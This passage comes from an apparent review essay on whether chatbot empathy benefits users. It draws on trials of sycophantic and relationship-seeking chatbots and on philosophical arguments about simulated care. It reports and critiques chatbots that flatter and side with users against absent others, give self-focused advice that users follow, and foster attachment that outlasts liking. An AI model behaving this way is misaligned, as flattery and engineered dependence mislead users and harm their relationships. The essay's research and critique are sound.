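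This idea fits a theory from social psychology. In 1959, John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued that people's satisfaction with a relationship depends on how it compares with what they have come to expect, while whether they stay depends on how it compares with their best available alternative. If a chatbot raises someone's expectations of a listener, she may be less satisfied with her friends but still see them as often, because a chatbot can't have dinner with her. The trial found both lower satisfaction and unchanged time with others.

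The researchers tested their explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect goes along with an intermediate change. Here, that change was in the gap between how understood participants felt by other people and by the chatbot. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points. The narrower gap accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.19-point loss in satisfaction, or 41%. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not account for the loss on its own, only in comparison with feeling understood by other people.

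Users of the two chatbots who had the same gap would differ in satisfaction by about 0.11 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the gap. Someone whose friends let her down that week will probably report both that people don't understand her and that her social life is disappointing, whichever chatbot she uses. The two measures would then be linked even if nobody was comparing friends with chatbots.

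Ibrahim and colleagues ran the study of 1,099 people mentioned earlier to test whether the chatbot also made people think worse of whoever they had quarrelled with. They found no increase in blame after one conversation, and people were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Resentment could still build up over twelve conversations.

A third possibility is that people's social lives really got slightly worse. In the study, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots', and its users were more inclined to follow it. If the woman takes Reply D's advice and refuses to apologise, the next family dinner may go badly, and she would be right to find it less satisfying. The study can't separate a real decline like this from a change in users' standards.

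If chatbots raise people's standards, that isn't always bad. A woman whose husband keeps interrupting her may learn from a chatbot what it is like to be listened to, and she would be right to be less satisfied with him. But a sycophantic chatbot sets an unfair standard. It has no bad days and no problems of its own to discuss, and some of what feels like understanding is agreement that a friend who knew the whole story couldn't honestly give. Holding friends to this standard would mean blaming them for the friction that Perry thinks people learn from.

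Some researchers worry that disappointed users will withdraw from other people. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and wellbeing, suggests that users may see AI companions as more attentive than real people and become less motivated to seek human company. PsyPost describes experiments in which people imagined talking to an emotionally intelligent chatbot and then reported less desire for offline relationships. But imagining a chatbot for a few minutes is very different from using one for weeks, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial people spent as much time with others as before.

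### What people choose after trying the alternatives

In the last of the five experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose one to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say that it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. So people could at least partly tell the difference between feeling understood and getting good advice, and many chose the chatbot that made them feel understood. Nearly half didn't, and a company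 that made agreement the default would override their preference.

Each conversation lasted only three exchanges, so participants chose based on a first impression. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that first impressions of a friendly chatbot can be misleading.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

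Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's internal activity directly to make it more or less relationship-seeking, meaning more or less inclined to joke, express emotion, claim to have had experiences, and show interest in a continuing relationship with the user. Each participant got one of five settings, from cold and formal to very friendly. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

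In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful.

Yet the friendly versions also made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the four weeks. People who had used them were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest at a moderately friendly setting rather than the friendliest, which people tended to find off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was only a little less friendly than that moderate setting.

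The friendly versions in Kirk and colleagues' study also made people feel more understood, by about 10 points, but that feeling declined over the month, faster than it did with the cold versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, it rose. The two studies used different models and questions, and Kirk and colleagues' measure also included feeling connected to the AI. The chatbots' behavior may also explain the different results. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with each new thing the user says, while a relationship-seeking one talks partly about itself, and users may tire of its claims to have a life. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of chatbot directly.

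After four weeks, the AI's relationship-seeking had made no detectable difference to users' emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. People felt a little more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this benefit shrank over time.

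The topic of conversation made more difference than the chatbot's friendliness. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, and concluded that the personal conversations probably hadn't done harm and that the political ones seemed to have done some good. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

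Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found no lasting benefit from advice either. In their trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Their long-term wellbeing was no better than that of people who had only had a casual conversation with it. This is mildly reassuring about harm, but it also means that people acted on a chatbot's advice about their lives without measurable benefit.

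### Loneliness

In experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to Sasin's business school summary of the same title, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely throughout the week, the loneliest benefited most, and participants had expected less benefit than they got. The summary also links the benefit to feeling heard. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor quoted in Schoenberger's article about the study, says it provides rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

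Momentary relief may not make someone less lonely in general. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students did one of three things every day for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student, randomly chosen. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and express care. The rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

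Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted the chatbot, Sam, ended up about as lonely as those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, so it produced the same kind of brief relief that De Freitas and colleagues found.

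Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of sympathetic messages can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks the students missed the chance to offer support in return. They expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards another student, and people may need to care for someone, as well as feel cared for, to stop feeling lonely.

A simpler possible explanation is that the students who texted a person felt less lonely because they had met someone they might see again, and who could invite them to a study group, for example. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. The chance of meeting again would still be an advantage over a chatbot,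 but it would have little to do with how well the person or the chatbot listens.

Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they were surrounded by people their own age. A housebound widower's only realistic alternative to a chatbot may be watching television. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC News that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. De Freitas and colleagues found that the loneliest people benefited most, which gives this some support, at least for short-term relief.

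### Heavy users and people who confide in chatbots

Average results can hide how the small number of heavy chatbot users fare. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them a text or voice version and a type of conversation. By the end, the 981 people who completed the trial were less lonely on average but socialised less. Those who had used ChatGPT most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence.

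The trial can't show whether ChatGPT relieves loneliness in small amounts or causes it in large ones. Every participant used ChatGPT, so nobody knows how loneliness would have changed without it. Participants also chose how much time to spend beyond five minutes, and lonely people may have talked for longer. More than 60% of the 2,539 people recruited didn't complete the trial, which adds uncertainty.

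Random assignment could show whether features such as voice make a difference. Phang and colleagues adjusted for time spent and report that people given a voice version were less lonely and less dependent than those given text. But the version may have affected how long people talked, in which case the adjustment could distort the comparison.

Companion apps raise the same problem of cause and effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, though about half described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users.

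This link was stronger among people who confided more in their chatbots, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with closeness and better wellbeing. One explanation is that confiding helps only if the listener responds in kind, as research on intimacy suggests. Another is that people who confided more may already have been unhappy before they used a chatbot. Among the most revealing conversations that users donated, 61% concerned emotional distress and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. The difference between people who confided more and those who confided less was also significant for only one of the two measures of companionship with which Zhang and colleagues could test it.

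People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that intense use went with poor wellbeing among these people, but the paper's own figures show the opposite. More intense use in general went with *higher* wellbeing, and this link was stronger for people with small social networks (a standardised coefficient of about 0.36 for someone one standard deviation below the average) than for those with large ones (about 0.14). Companionship was linked to lower wellbeing to about the same degree whatever the size of someone's network. So chatbots didn't seem to make up for a lack of friends, but the survey gives no reason to think that companionship is especially bad for people who have few.

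Studies that follow the same people over time provide limited evidence about cause and effect. PsyPost describes research in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and chatbot use seemed to make them lonelier later. One of the two effects did not appear in a second analysis, which measured social connection, and the researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory. Such studies can show which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as an illness that first keeps someone at home with a chatbot and then makes them gradually lose friends.

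### Attachment and addiction

People become attached to chatbots. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot rather than just leave. An article from Harvard D3, a research institute, cites a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

It is much less clear whether anyone is addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. These accounts show that some people feel unable to stop, but not how common that is. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. However, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction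 to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. Many researchers have borrowed their criteria from gaming or internet use, and these may fit a relationship badly, because constant preoccupation, a warning sign in gambling, is fairly normal in the first month of a romance.

Questionnaires can also make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. A questionnaire that produces a rate this high may be measuring ordinary use.

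Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting it, because addicts often crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split in chatbot users, and 23% of participants in the trial became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

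This is the best experimental evidence that friendliness can create some kind of dependence, but the pattern falls well short of addiction. Liking and sadness can each rise or fall over a month, so with only four possible combinations, random variation in answers would put some participants in this one. The sadness also rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The researchers didn't find that these people had neglected work or friends, or had tried to stop and failed.

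*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, suggests looking instead at how people cope when they lose a particular chatbot or when it changes. On this view, the woman isn't unwell just because she would miss hers, but it would be concerning if she were still too upset to get on with her life months after an update changed its personality.

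## Whether feeling understood by a machine is good in itself

The trials found that people usually feel better just after talking to a chatbot, but that little of the improvement lasts. One person could accept those results and still think the comfort is worth having, as a good meal is worth having even if it changes nothing afterwards. Another could think it is worth very little, because nobody was listening. Another trial wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the results.

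Suppose the woman who left her sister out reads Reply B, which tells her that her dread of another row makes sense and so does her hurt, and she feels understood. There are three different claims one could make about that feeling:

- It is good for its own sake, so her evening has gone better even if nothing comes of it.
- It is good for what it leads to, such as a night's sleep or a calmer phone call to her sister.
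- It is good only when it matches a fact, meaning that someone or something really does understand her.

Experiments can test whether feeling understood by a machine has any effects. Whether the feeling is good in itself, or only when the person is in fact understood, depends on what makes someone's life go well for them.

### What theories of wellbeing imply about Reply B

Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out.

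**Hedonists** think that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. If Reply B eases the woman's hurt for an hour, that relief counts in full, whoever or whatever wrote the words. A hedonist can still criticise the reply, but only for its effect on how she or other people feel later. If she takes the reply as a yes, never calls, and the silence lasts until Christmas, the unhappiness that follows outweighs the hour of relief.

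*The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) describes Fred Feldman's "truth-adjusted" hedonism, on which a pleasure adds more to someone's life if it is pleasure in something true. On this view, the value of the woman's pleasure would depend on what she is pleased about. If she is relieved that her dread was reasonable, her relief counts in full, because it was. If she is glad that someone is worried about her tonight, her gladness counts for less, because as far as anyone knows the chatbot isn't worried.

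**Desire theorists** think that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. The thing they want has to happen, so they can be wrong about whether they have got it. Reply B gave the woman what she wanted if she wanted to feel less awful, but not if she wanted to know whether she had been right. If she wanted somebody to care, she probably didn't get that either, even if she feels better.

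People seem to differ in whether they want to be understood or just to feel comforted. In an experiment by Anat Perry and her colleagues, Nautilus reports, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's response to an emotional experience rather than get a chatbot's immediately. They said they wanted "someone who could truly understand them". The other 60% preferred the immediate reply, so many of them may have wanted the comfort itself.

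Some desire theorists count only what people would want if they were fully informed. The woman knows that a chatbot wrote Reply B, but she may not have considered that if her sister described the same quarrel from the other side, it would probably tell her sister that her feelings made sense too. Realizing this needn't spoil the comfort of Reply B, since both sisters' feelings can make sense, but it would spoil the comfort of Reply D, because the sisters can't both be entirely in the right.

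**Objective-list theorists** think several things are good for people, typically including knowledge, friendship and enjoyment. Reply B gives the woman some enjoyment, or at least relief. It gives her little knowledge, and no friendship as the philosopher Valerie Tiberius describes it in the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* (2026). Ideal friends care about each other for their own sake, and today's chatbots can't care. Tiberius adds that a relationship can fall short of this and still be useful or fun.

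A common objection to objective-list theories is that they count things as good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theories reply that something on the list benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. On such a view, a woman gets the full benefit of being understood only when she also feels understood. Her husband's perfect knowledge of her does her little good if he leaves her feeling alone, and a chatbot that makes her feel understood without understanding her gives her only a pleasant hour.

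The study of Dutch newlyweds found that accurate knowledge added almost nothing to a marriage, but it measured this by asking the couples how satisfied, close and trusting they felt. A questionnaire of that kind could not detect whether being understood is good for people in some way they don't feel.

Philosophers have long disputed whether there are any such benefits. Suppose two women each get Reply B from their best friend. One friend wrote it herself, and the other had a chatbot write it and sent it without reading it. Neither woman ever finds out, and they feel exactly the same. *Experientialism* is the view that nothing can change someone's wellbeing without changing their experience, which implies that the two women are equally well off that evening. Many philosophers dismiss this view without seriously considering it. In *It's Good to Be Loved*, a talk about chatbots, Tiberius argues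 that the view is harder to reject than they assume, but thinks there is a principled way to do so.

### Starting from the person who needs comfort

The best-known defence of simulated empathy avoids most of these questions. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, don't ask whether a language model can have empathy. They ask how its expressions of empathy make people feel. The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is even a good thing, and one of them, Paul Bloom, wrote a book called *Against Empathy*. Their argument goes roughly like this:

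1. Expressions of empathy can make people feel understood, validated and cared for, whatever lies behind them.
2. People who feel this way more often may flourish more.
3. Humans often fail to express empathy when someone needs it, and AI systems don't fail in the same ways.
4. So AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare.

Much of the argument depends on the third step. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of empathising, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules for those they feel sorry for. Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic experiments and saw none of these failings.

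That was informal testing of an early chatbot, and later evidence casts doubt on the last item. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with posters whom the Reddit forum had condemned. If that is favouritism, it favours the user over people outside the conversation, such as the woman's sister. Inzlicht and colleagues did warn that unconditional empathy could validate someone's wish to exploit the people close to them.

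The second step looks weaker than it did in early 2024, since the later trials found that users can feel more understood without any lasting gain in wellbeing. But the argument can hold without a large or lasting gain, because it depends on a comparison with what people would otherwise get, which is often no reply or a tired one. For example, the woman awake at three in the morning can wake a friend, lie there, or type to the machine.

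Still, the conclusion is only that simulated empathy could be useful. Inzlicht and colleagues want researchers to study empathy from the recipient's side. Recipients can report whether they feel cared for, but not whether they are missing something they haven't noticed, so their reports can't show whether the feeling is good only when it is accurate.

### When a reply gets someone right

Defenders can also accept that the feeling should match a fact and argue that sometimes it does. Suppose the woman tells the chatbot about the last holiday and her sister's silence, but doesn't mention her mother. The chatbot suggests that she may also be afraid her mother will have to take sides, and that fear is what has kept her awake. Her description must have given the system enough information to infer a worry she hadn't typed. ELIZA, which mostly repeated people's own words back to them, couldn't do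 that. If she now feels understood, she is responding to real evidence, and the evidence is just as good if the chatbot has no inner life.

Feeling understood may also tell her something about other people. A language model learns from what people have written, so if it can predict her worry, others have probably had the same one. If she thought she was strange to be so upset, she now has some reason to think she isn't. An accurate picture of her situation also makes good advice more likely, and having the worry put into words may help her explain it to her mother.

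Naming the woman's worry correctly is stronger evidence that the system has grasped her situation if the worry is unusual. Suppose a system that had grasped her situation would always name the right worry, and she starts out thinking it equally likely that this one has grasped it or is just guessing. If 80% of people in a family quarrel fear that a parent will take sides, a system that named this fear every time would be right 80% of the time, so its success with her should raise her confidence only to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. If 5% of people had the worry, her confidence should rise to about 95%. Fortune-tellers profit from guessing common worries, and much of what a chatbot offers an upset person is probably closer to that kind of guess.

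Even a chatbot's very specific guess about a user shows only that the reply fits her. When a friend tells her that her feelings make sense, the friend is often also hinting at support at the next family dinner, which a chatbot can't give because it won't be there.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that feelings aren't all that matters. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines scientists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance and forget that you chose them. A 1989 version adds the experience of "loving someone and being loved in return". Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has made for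 them.

Bramble sets out the experience machine as an argument against hedonism. If hedonism were true, the argument goes, plugging into the machine would be the best life for someone. It wouldn't be, so hedonism is false.

Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?*, apply the thought experiment to chatbots. Their argument can be put this way:

1. People's lives go better when they are in contact with reality, apart from how this feels.
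2. Someone who feels cared for by a person who does care is in contact with reality in this respect. Someone who feels cared for by a system without empathy isn't.
3. So the second person lacks something valuable, even if the two feel the same.

Hedonists have replies. Many people who imagine that they are *already* in such a machine say they wouldn't want to leave, which suggests that some of the reluctance to plug in is just a preference for the way things are. Roger Crisp has proposed that caring about genuineness helped early humans avoid being tricked, so it could feel important to us even if only pleasure were good. Bramble objects that critics like Crisp still have to explain how a useful desire became a judgement about what is good for *other* people, and which of our judgements about wellbeing we could trust if we rejected this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats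 the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of this thought experiment alone.

Even if Nozick is right about the machine, the woman's situation is different. She knows she is talking to a chatbot, whereas the machine's user has forgotten being in a tank. She talks to the chatbot for ten minutes and then has to get up for work. The quarrel they discuss really happened, and she decides what to say about it. Nozick allowed that people might learn things from such a machine and that its pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

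He also set aside whether plugging in would beat a terrible alternative, because he was asking what the best life would be. Inzlicht and colleagues ask what would improve on the comfort people now get. Both could be right, because a machine's reply can be much better than lying awake alone and still lack something a friend's reply has.

Nozick's other example fits some users better. A man is happy because he believes that his friends admire his art, his wife is faithful and his children love him, but all of them are pretending. He would be devastated to learn the truth, and few of us would want that life for our own children. A user who believes that her companion app loves her is in much the same position, but the woman with Reply B is not, because she has no such belief.

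But her feelings may not match what she knows. Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher writing in The Conversation (2024), points out that people who know a machine has no feelings still react to it as if it did. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. So part of the woman's comfort may be a response to care that she knows isn't there. That seems a minor flaw in one evening, but if she got most of her comfort this way for years, her life would begin to resemble the one Nozick described. Tiberius calls a world in which chatbots replace human relationships a dystopia.

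### Empathy that someone chose to give

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, explains why people like simulated empathy less once they know its source. One reason is that they want someone to share their pain or joy, and knowing that an AI produced the words destroys any sense of sharing. The other concerns cost:

1. Empathy takes time and emotional effort, and people have a limited supply of both.
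2. So when someone spends it on a particular person, this shows that the person matters to them.
3. An AI system gives up nothing to produce a sympathetic reply.
4. So its reply can't show that the user matters.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object that this makes too much depend on the recipient's attitude, since a mother's empathy is valuable whether or not her child thinks it is genuine. Attitudes also change, as in an experiment they cite, where people told beforehand that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than people told it was manipulative or had no motives. Tagesson and Stenseke expect that future systems devoted to one person will convince people that the care is genuine.

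The example of the mother seems to me to help Perry, a sceptic might answer, and the sceptic would have a point.

The mother's empathy is valuable despite the child's doubts because she really cares. If facts about the giver can make empathy valuable when the recipient doubts it, they can also make it less valuable when the recipient is convinced. The experiment shows that a sentence of introduction can change what people believe about a machine's motives, though it doesn't change the motives themselves.

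Their objection to the argument that empathy is worth more when it takes effort is better. They describe a study in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more willing to hug someone from another group. It's hard to believe that those hugs were worth less because they came more easily. Some people comfort their children effortlessly and love them no less for it. Effort is evidence that someone cares, which is what we want to know, and that evidence is useful mainly when we aren't sure.

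Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy as a sign of how someone will treat them in future, and that AI-written replies lose credibility because they no longer convey effort. On this account, the value of empathy depends largely on what it leads to. A friend's clumsy message at midnight is valuable partly because it suggests that she would also come to the hospital. A chatbot's sympathetic message predicts that the chatbot will answer tomorrow night as well, but the user already knew that.

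If people look for effort in empathy, AI-generated empathy could also make human empathy less meaningful. Once anyone can produce a thoughtful paragraph in seconds, one from a friend is weaker evidence of effort than it used to be. Perry, quoted in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), warns that the more people rely on AI for their messages, "the more our words risk feeling hollow". The woman would lose something too, even if she never used a chatbot.

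### Empathy in medicine

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI in medicine is impossible, unethical or both. All three also signed the letter by Shteynberg and colleagues, as did Perry, so the case against simulated empathy comes from a fairly small circle. Their argument has two halves:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining what a situation is like for this particular patient, guided by an emotional response to them.
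2. AI systems have no emotions to guide them and no intention to help anyone.
3. So they can offer only an imitation of clinical empathy.
4. If patients take the imitation for the real thing, someone has deceived them. If they know what it is, they probably won't get the same benefits, and calling it "empathy" teaches the public to expect less from doctors and nurses.
5. So offering it as empathy is wrong either way.

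Feeling understood by a doctor has practical benefits. Patients often test a doctor with a hint, such as an anxious remark that a headache "just kept coming back", and tell the full story only if the doctor seems to notice it. Patients ignore about half of all medical recommendations. They are more likely to follow advice from a doctor they trust, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried. People with cancer cope better with the diagnosis when they sense that the doctor feels for them.

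These claims are about the effects of feeling understood. Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that patients must *feel* the empathy to benefit, so trials would have to test whether a machine could produce the same results. The answer may differ between the three benefits. People often confide more in a machine because they are less afraid of its judgement, which could help with taking a medical history. It's harder to see how a machine's worry could reassure a patient who knows the facts.

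The first half of the argument depends on what empathy means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI systems can plausibly do this, but adopting an easier definition doesn't give patients anything they lacked. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests a more useful approach: asking what each job requires. An assistant that helps someone with daily tasks may need only to recognise frustration, whereas patients in psychotherapy or with a long-term illness may need to feel that someone cares about them.

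Montemayor and colleagues make one exception. Competent patients who know they are using an AI may benefit from something like a "smart journal" that gives them feedback on how they seem to be feeling. Reply B is close to this. Inzlicht and colleagues also insist that users must know the empathy comes from a machine. So despite their papers' titles, both groups would accept giving the woman something like Reply B. They disagree about whether to call it empathy and how much it is likely to help her.

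### Recognition by another person

Misselhorn's objection would hold even if the machine worked perfectly. In The Conversation, Misselhorn says that empathy requires feeling something of what the other person feels, which no current AI system can do, and then argues that replacing human empathy is a failure of respect:

1. People who suffer have a moral claim to have their suffering recognised by someone who can really understand it.
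2. To give them a machine in place of such a person is to assume that it doesn't matter whether anybody listens.
3. Treating people on that assumption treats them as objects.
4. So using simulated empathy to replace carers or therapists is disrespectful, even when it comforts people.

This is an argument about how some people treat others, and it applies best to institutions. If a care home sends its evening staff home and gives residents tablet computers instead, it has decided that they need calming but not company. The woman's friends are asleep, and she has no claim on them at three in the morning, so nobody has denied her recognition if she opens an app. The argument gives no reason to think her comfort is worthless. *Why care resists coding* makes a similar distinction in medicine. It objects mainly to AI that replaces part of the relationship with a patient, and much less to AI that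 supports clinicians who remain answerable for the care.

The first premise may also be too strong. Being recognised by a stranger who is paid to listen has some value, but it's doubtful that everyone who is sad has a right to it. Misselhorn is more convincing about what recognition is. If the woman's sister says, "I can see that you were dreading it," their relationship changes. The chatbot can say the same thing, perhaps with better timing, without changing the woman's relationship with anyone.

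Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that people can't be friends with an AI because they can't be a friend *to* it. A friend cares about the other's good for its own sake, and an AI has no good of its own to care about. This is a claim about what friendship is, but it fits the trial of the chatbot Sam, whose users gave it little sympathy in return and became no less lonely.

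### Diaries and novels

Comfort can be worth having even when nobody cares, as the comfort of diaries and novels shows. People who write in diaries when they are miserable often feel better, and nobody thinks they have been cheated. They feel better because they have put the trouble into words. Some of the comfort a chatbot gives comes about in the same way, particularly when it prompts someone to say more. But a chatbot also replies, which can give users the impression that someone has understood them, and a diarist never has that impression.

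Novels are a closer comparison, because a reader can feel that a character is exactly like her even though the character doesn't exist and the author died before she was born. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to television characters, whom viewers can care about while knowing they are made up. Philosophy News' *Seeking Existential Solidarity in the Age of AI* replies that there is a person behind a story. Readers take comfort from hearing that someone else was lost or heartbroken and came through it, and a chatbot, "having neither lived nor loved", can't give them that comfort.

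This is partly right. A novelist's grief can be invented, and fiction often consoles readers who know nothing about the author's life. There are also people behind a chatbot's words, because the model learned from what they wrote. Their experiences reach the reader mixed together and without names, much as they do in old songs and proverbs. But a reader can't learn from the chatbot that any one person felt exactly this and survived it.

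Chatbots also differ from novels and diaries in that they regularly write as if they were worried about the user. A novel can comfort a reader by showing her that someone else has felt as she does, and Reply B offers the woman similar comfort when it says that her dread makes sense. But neither a novel nor a diary offers anything like a chatbot's "I'm so sorry you're going through this," so the comparison can't justify that statement.

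### Understanding without feeling

Reply B can match a fact only if a system without feelings can understand someone. We often say that people understand feelings they don't share. A biographer can understand a long-dead general's fear of disgrace, and a good divorce lawyer knows what a client dreads without dreading it. In both cases, understanding seems to mean having an accurate picture of someone's situation and reactions, including ones they haven't mentioned. A language model could have at least part of such a picture.

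Montemayor and colleagues reply that human empathy doesn't work by inference. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, they point out that people don't learn they are sad by noticing their own drooping head, or work out that a friend is sad by matching her expression to their own past behaviour. Her sadness moves them, and this guides what they notice. On this view, an AI can only infer, so if it notices the right thing, it does so by luck.

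The description of human empathy seems right, but a system that consistently identifies people's feelings correctly is not doing so by "luck". Participants in the labelling experiments seemed to agree, since they rated the AI lower mainly for claiming to share their feelings or care about them.

Experience may still teach something that nothing else can. The biographer and the lawyer have both been afraid of something, and can use that to imagine other fears. A system that has never felt anything might describe dread perfectly and not know what it is like. If so, it understands the woman much as a well-read only child understands sibling quarrels, though with a larger gap in experience. This limits its understanding but doesn't make it false.

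So the answer differs between the three parts of feeling understood that Reis and his colleagues described. The woman can be right that the reply captures her situation. She can also be right that her reaction was reasonable, because that doesn't depend on who points it out. But if she believes that the chatbot respects her or is concerned about her, no known fact supports that belief.

Farzulla (2025) would resist this division, having argued that a relationship with an AI is a genuine friendship if it works like one, whether or not the AI is conscious. Farzulla's criteria include consistent engagement, trust, mutual growth and "non-judgmental acceptance". A sycophantic chatbot would easily meet the last of these, and the list omits concern for the other person's good, which Aristotle thought separates a friend from a flatterer. By contrast, Ajeesh and Joseph (2025), in *The compassion illusion*,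 worry that people mistake the recognition of their emotions for someone's sharing in them. But users who recognize that a chatbot has described their problem well and doesn't care about them aren't making that mistake, and they may still feel better.

### If some AI systems had feelings

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems may already have lives that go well or badly for them. If a chatbot could feel concern, a user who felt cared for might be right, and the argument from the experience machine would no longer apply to her. Lott and Hasselberger's argument would also fail, because the chatbot would have a good of its own for her to care about.

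Even a chatbot with feelings would have to feel something about *her*, and it might write paragraphs of sympathy while feeling nothing about her sister. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, a review of Tiberius's 2026 book on friendship and chatbots, Tiberius thinks a conscious machine's mind would be so alien to ours that mutual care would be almost impossible. Montemayor and colleagues say even conscious machines would lack the social and emotional motivation that empathy needs, but they give little argument for ruling out such motivation in advance.

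The woman couldn't tell from the replies whether the system was sorry, because a system trained to write "I'm so sorry" would write it either way. If it was sorry, she would also have to worry about the system itself, since a being that can care about her troubles might mind having to listen to millions of other people's with no way to stop.

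## When producing the feeling is deception or manipulation

A friend who tells the woman "I understand how hard this is" usually implies that he has grasped what happened, feels some of her distress, and wants things to go better for her. A chatbot can write the same sentence, but as far as anyone knows, only the first could be true of it. If she comes away believing the other two, someone may have deceived her.

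Deceiving people means giving them a false belief, and most philosophers add that the deceiver must do so on purpose. Manipulation is harder to define, because people can manipulate each other using only true sentences. Reply B, which validates the woman's feelings without answering her question, might therefore be manipulative even if every word is true.

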